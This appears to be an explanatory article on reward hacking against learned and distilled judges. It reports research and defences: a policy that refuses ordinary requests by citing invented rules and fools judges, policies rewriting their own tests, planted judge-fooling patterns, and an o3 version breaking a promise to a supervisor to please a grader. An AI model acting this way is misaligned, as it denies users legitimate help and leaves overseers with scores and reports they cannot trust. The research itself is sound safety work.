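A developer could not have predicted this from the judges' agreement with the teacher on held-out answers. The table shows agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It also includes variants the team trained to find out what caused the difference.

| Judge | Agreement with the teacher | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
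|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the teacher's criteria | 89.7 | Collapse |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO only | 85.1 | Collapse |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO only | 86.0 | Collapse |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the teacher | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the teacher | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the teacher more closely than the successful 4B judge did. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point but had opposite effects.

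### High scores for refusing to answer

The steep late rise was a different kind of reward hacking. The Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing invented rules, and to add text endorsing the refusal. The team read about 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. gpt-oss-120b's judging prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to answers crafted to win high ones. The team rewrote the prompt several times, sometimes to target this exact trick, but the judge was still fooled.

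Other judges fell for it too. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. These are win rates after a correction for style, with leading models of 2025 for comparison:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
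| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

An 8B model that refuses to write scored higher on this measure of creative writing than GPT-4.1, the model judging it. The two Qwen policies did not score as high on the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models.

The pairwise judge in the table is an 8B model that compares two answers instead of grading one. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Because the judge had to compare every pair, training took about six times as long. Without reasoning, the judge agreed with the teacher on 90.0% of pairs, and the policy's gold scores collapsed again. With reasoning, it agreed on 94.8%, and the policy learned to deceive GPT-4.1 on both parts of the benchmark, with win rates of 99.2% and 97.2% without the style correction.

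### When the teacher is the weak point

The variants suggest that copying the teacher's reasoning was essential. Policies exploited judges that learned to reason through GRPO alone, without training on the teacher's reasoning, much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges. Giving the 14B judge criteria the teacher had written for each instruction raised its agreement but did not prevent the collapse.

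The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The team trained 8B judges on shorter reasoning from the same teacher. Policies trained with judges that wrote about 43 tokens per answer hacked the reward severely. Judges that wrote about 200 tokens produced better policies, but on average these were still worse than policies trained with the judge that learned from the teacher's full reasoning, which wrote about 980.

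This helps explain why verdict-only judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges did in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The reasoning judges in that paper learned by reinforcement learning, as did the ones that failed here.

A plausible explanation is that each judge has some flaws of its own and some that it shares with the teacher. A policy trained with a non-reasoning judge soon finds a flaw that the teacher doesn't share, so the gold score falls. A judge that has copied the teacher's reasoning has fewer flaws of its own, and training continues until the policy finds a flaw that the teacher shares. The untuned Qwen3 4B model, used as a reasoning judge, improved gold scores only slightly, which supports the view that copying the teacher's reasoning made the difference.

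If this reading is right, neither a more faithful copy of the teacher nor more of its labels can help once the teacher is the weak point. The usual warning sign, a falling gold score, also disappears. A second language model may not detect the problem either, since GPT-4.1 also missed it. A person reading a few dozen answers would notice it at once, and so would a program that counted refusals of harmless requests. Such checks take little enough effort to run on every saved copy of a policy.

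### Which flaw the policy finds first

A judge can have many flaws, but a policy usually exploits only one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from two rates measured before training: how often the starting policy produces a certain pattern, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying the two rates by the number of answers per training step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

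If the policy writes 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. A pattern that appears in only 0.5% of answers but fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge rejects it more often. In the main experiments, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern was 1.92, so the policy would probably not have exploited the rarer one.

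The judges in these experiments accepted or rejected a policy's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the known answer. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that contain no mathematics, such as a single bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The starting policy, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, produced one of them in 19 of 174,760 answers. Exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted them all.

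The team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern was planted at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. The team trained three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each rate. This let them separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of the judge's tendency to overrate it.

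Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The next table compares ways of predicting it. The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges and gives the probability that an exploited pattern ranks above an unexploited one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Prediction based on | First exploited pattern named, of 12 | Exploited pattern ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
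| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's rate of wrong acceptance | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure (the product of the two rates) but did not rank highest on either rate alone. The team also ran six tests with just two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose the patterns so that the one with higher exposure ranked lower on one of the separate rates. The pattern with higher exposure was exploited first in all six tests.

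Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the first exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards when its exploitation began. If exploitation begins after 400 rewards, the pattern with an exposure of 3.1 would reach that number in about 130 steps at its initial rate. The pattern with an exposure of 1.2 would take about 350 steps, more than the 300 in a run. In practice, the rate rises as training reinforces the pattern, so exploitation begins somewhat sooner.

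The prediction covers only the start of exploitation. In several runs a different pattern later took over, and in some cases its exposure was below 1.5. The new pattern always had a higher acceptance rate than the one it replaced. When one pattern fills most of a group, its reward no longer exceeds the group's average, and GRPO then favours anything the judge accepts more often.

### The policy's starting habits

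A judge's exposure to exploitation depends on the policy as well as the judge, so a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. A 1.5B judge fine-tuned to check answers had an accuracy of 0.979 on ordinary answers, compared with 0.933 for the original model, which was also used as a judge. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, while the original did so on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. A 0.5B judge that accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems was never exploited, so resistance doesn't require a large model.

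Fine-tuning data can introduce habits that reinforcement learning later exploits. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples of cheating made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data, and the cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning. A policy trained on a teacher's answers could likewise start with stylistic habits that the teacher overrates. Ordinary policies already write lists, so a bias towards lists could affect many answers from the first step of reinforcement learning. This may be why lists and length appear so often in accounts of reward hacking.

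Blocking a single pattern helped little. The team repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. When the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, the policy began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four repeated runs, while the judge's rate of wrong acceptance did so in none.

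### Why hard questions are riskier

All 12 runs that showed exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy, and in seven of those pairs, only the run on hard problems showed exploitation.

The GRPO advantage accounts for at least part of this. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers early in training, so an accepted exploit stood out from its group and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted about two-thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

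Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, saw something similar in programming. They let a 3B-parameter policy and a 4B-parameter policy edit the function that tested their code. At first the policies rewrote the tests badly and gained little, so they went back to solving the problems. When correct solutions proved too rare to bring much reward, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. With easier problems, the 4B policy kept solving them, but the 3B policy still went back to rewriting the tests. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each update made this behaviour return sooner.

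These results support both starting with questions the policy can often answer and measuring exposure before training. The measurement took 4,000 sampled answers for each set of problems, about 5% of the number in a full run. But the evidence for exposure comes from one 1.5B policy, integer-answer mathematics and patterns that the researchers planted. The audit also needs a list of patterns to look for. The refusals that gpt-oss-120b misjudged were not planted and developed over hundreds of steps, so an audit of the starting policy might well have missed them.

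### KL penalties

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14B non-reasoning judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the gold score still collapsed in every case. Gao and colleagues had also found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score.

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰ for a five-point lead on the 0–9 scale, although GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes the exact figure. So small a penalty can hardly restrain a policy that has found a serious flaw in the reward model. A much larger penalty would stop the hacking by keeping the policy from changing, but that would also hold back real improvement.

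### Retraining on the changed policy's answers

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether labelling the changed policy's answers and training again would fix a stale reward model. A 7-billion-parameter gold judge labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters on these labels, then used it to fine-tune a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. They used the new policy to write the next set of answers and repeated the cycle for four rounds.

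After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Pooling the labels from every round worked best, while using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample helped less. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all left a small amount of over-optimisation.

Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also important. When the team instead kept training the previous round's policy, the policy could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Averaging the old and new weights gave steadier progress but did not fix the most over-optimised policies. A developer who discovers reward hacking late is therefore better off discarding the policy but keeping the labels.

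Retraining suits distilled reward models because the teacher can label new answers without waiting for people. Four rounds of this size need 8,000 labelled answers, about 3% of the number in UltraFeedback. But Wolf and colleagues used very small models, and their gold judge's labels were correct by definition. In the gpt-oss-120b experiment, relabelling would have given the deceptive refusals high scores again, and the new judge would have learned to reward them more confidently.

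### Training a reward model on its own mistakes

Retraining can fix a flaw only after the policy has found it. REFORM, a method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for flaws in advance by reversing reward-guided decoding. A policy trained to write good answers chooses among its likely next tokens, guided towards those that lower the reward. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad answers while the guidance raises their scores.

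REFORM keeps a new answer if the reward model misranks it against the original answer it is paired with. It then adds the corrected pair to the training data and retrains the reward model from scratch. Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these have the most influence. The two searches together enlarged the dataset by about a tenth.

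They tested the method on two sets of human preferences about helpfulness and safety, and altered the test answers by adding padding, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

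The retrained reward models were also at least as useful as the originals. When they guided best-of-16, PPO or DPO, the resulting policies received slightly better safety ratings from Gemini, and their text remained equally readable. However, the PPO runs stopped early, and the experiments did not track a gold score through prolonged training. They show that REFORM repairs some flaws, but not how much longer a policy must train before it exploits another.

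The method also assumes that the well-trained policy's answers are still good after the search has distorted them. With a distilled reward model, the teacher could check each answer before it enters the training data. This would correct the reward model's errors on answers that the teacher grades properly, but not the teacher's own errors.

### Reading the policy's hidden states

Wu and Tang take a signal from the policy's hidden states, so their method does not depend on a judge noticing the problem. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in whether someone games a measure or serves its purpose, then averaged the differences between the hidden states for the two sentences to get a "shortcut" direction. An answer's shortcut score measures how far its hidden state points in that direction. In comparisons between an answer that rewrote the tests and one that did not, the answer that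 rewrote them had the higher shortcut score 97% of the time.

During GRPO, they standardised the shortcut scores within each group. If an answer's standardised score z was above zero, they multiplied its reward by

1 − 2σ(z)

before calculating the advantages. For z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73 and the multiplier is −0.46, so a full reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. The multiplier is negative for any answer with an above-average shortcut score, which means that some honest answers lose their reward too.

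The table compares this method with removing the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the policy writes, and with penalising answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 identifies as cheating. The "cheating" columns give the percentage of answers that rewrote the tests when the policy could, and the "solved" columns give the percentage of problems solved when it could not rewrite them.

| Training | 4B policy, cheating | 4B policy, solved | 3B policy, cheating | 3B policy, solved |
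|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Altered hidden states | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from Claude | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Adjusted reward | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Adjusting the reward worked much better than altering the hidden states directly, and somewhat better than the penalty from Claude. Removing access to the tests worked best, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that this is usually simpler. There is no equivalent fix for a learned reward model, because any policy that can write text can exploit the model's flaws.

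The experiments did not use a learned reward model. Rewriting a test is also an unusually clear form of cheating, so padding an answer or flattering the reader may not produce the same internal signal. A policy could also learn to cheat without activating the shortcut direction. Ordinary training left the direction almost unchanged, but Wu and Tang measured this in policies that had not been trained against it.

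### Policies that side with the grader

A policy can exploit a flaw without modelling its grader, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. A more capable policy might also learn to infer what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking policy behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

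The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between a grader's preferences and users' preferences. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If a model uses a style 80% of the time when the grader prefers it and 30% of the time when the users do, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 points.

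To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method gave the expected result in nearly every comparison, but in three of four tests it did not show that the model trained to please users favoured them over the grader. That model had learned its role less thoroughly than the other two.

Across four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, the average gap in the grader's favour on 14 coding tests grew as training went on. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

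The honesty tests showed the same trend. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. After training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test that tempted the model to falsify reports gave similar results.

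Training on exploitable rewards seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks by changing the tests. On one coding style, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose less, from 2 points to 15. The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the study did not include small policies trained on a distilled reward.

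If such policies become reward-seeking, the other remedies may be less effective than they appear. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post about the same study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that penalising bad behaviour might only teach a model what its grader now rewards. A corrected reward model could then improve the policy's answers when the policy expects to be graded, but leave its behaviour unchanged otherwise.
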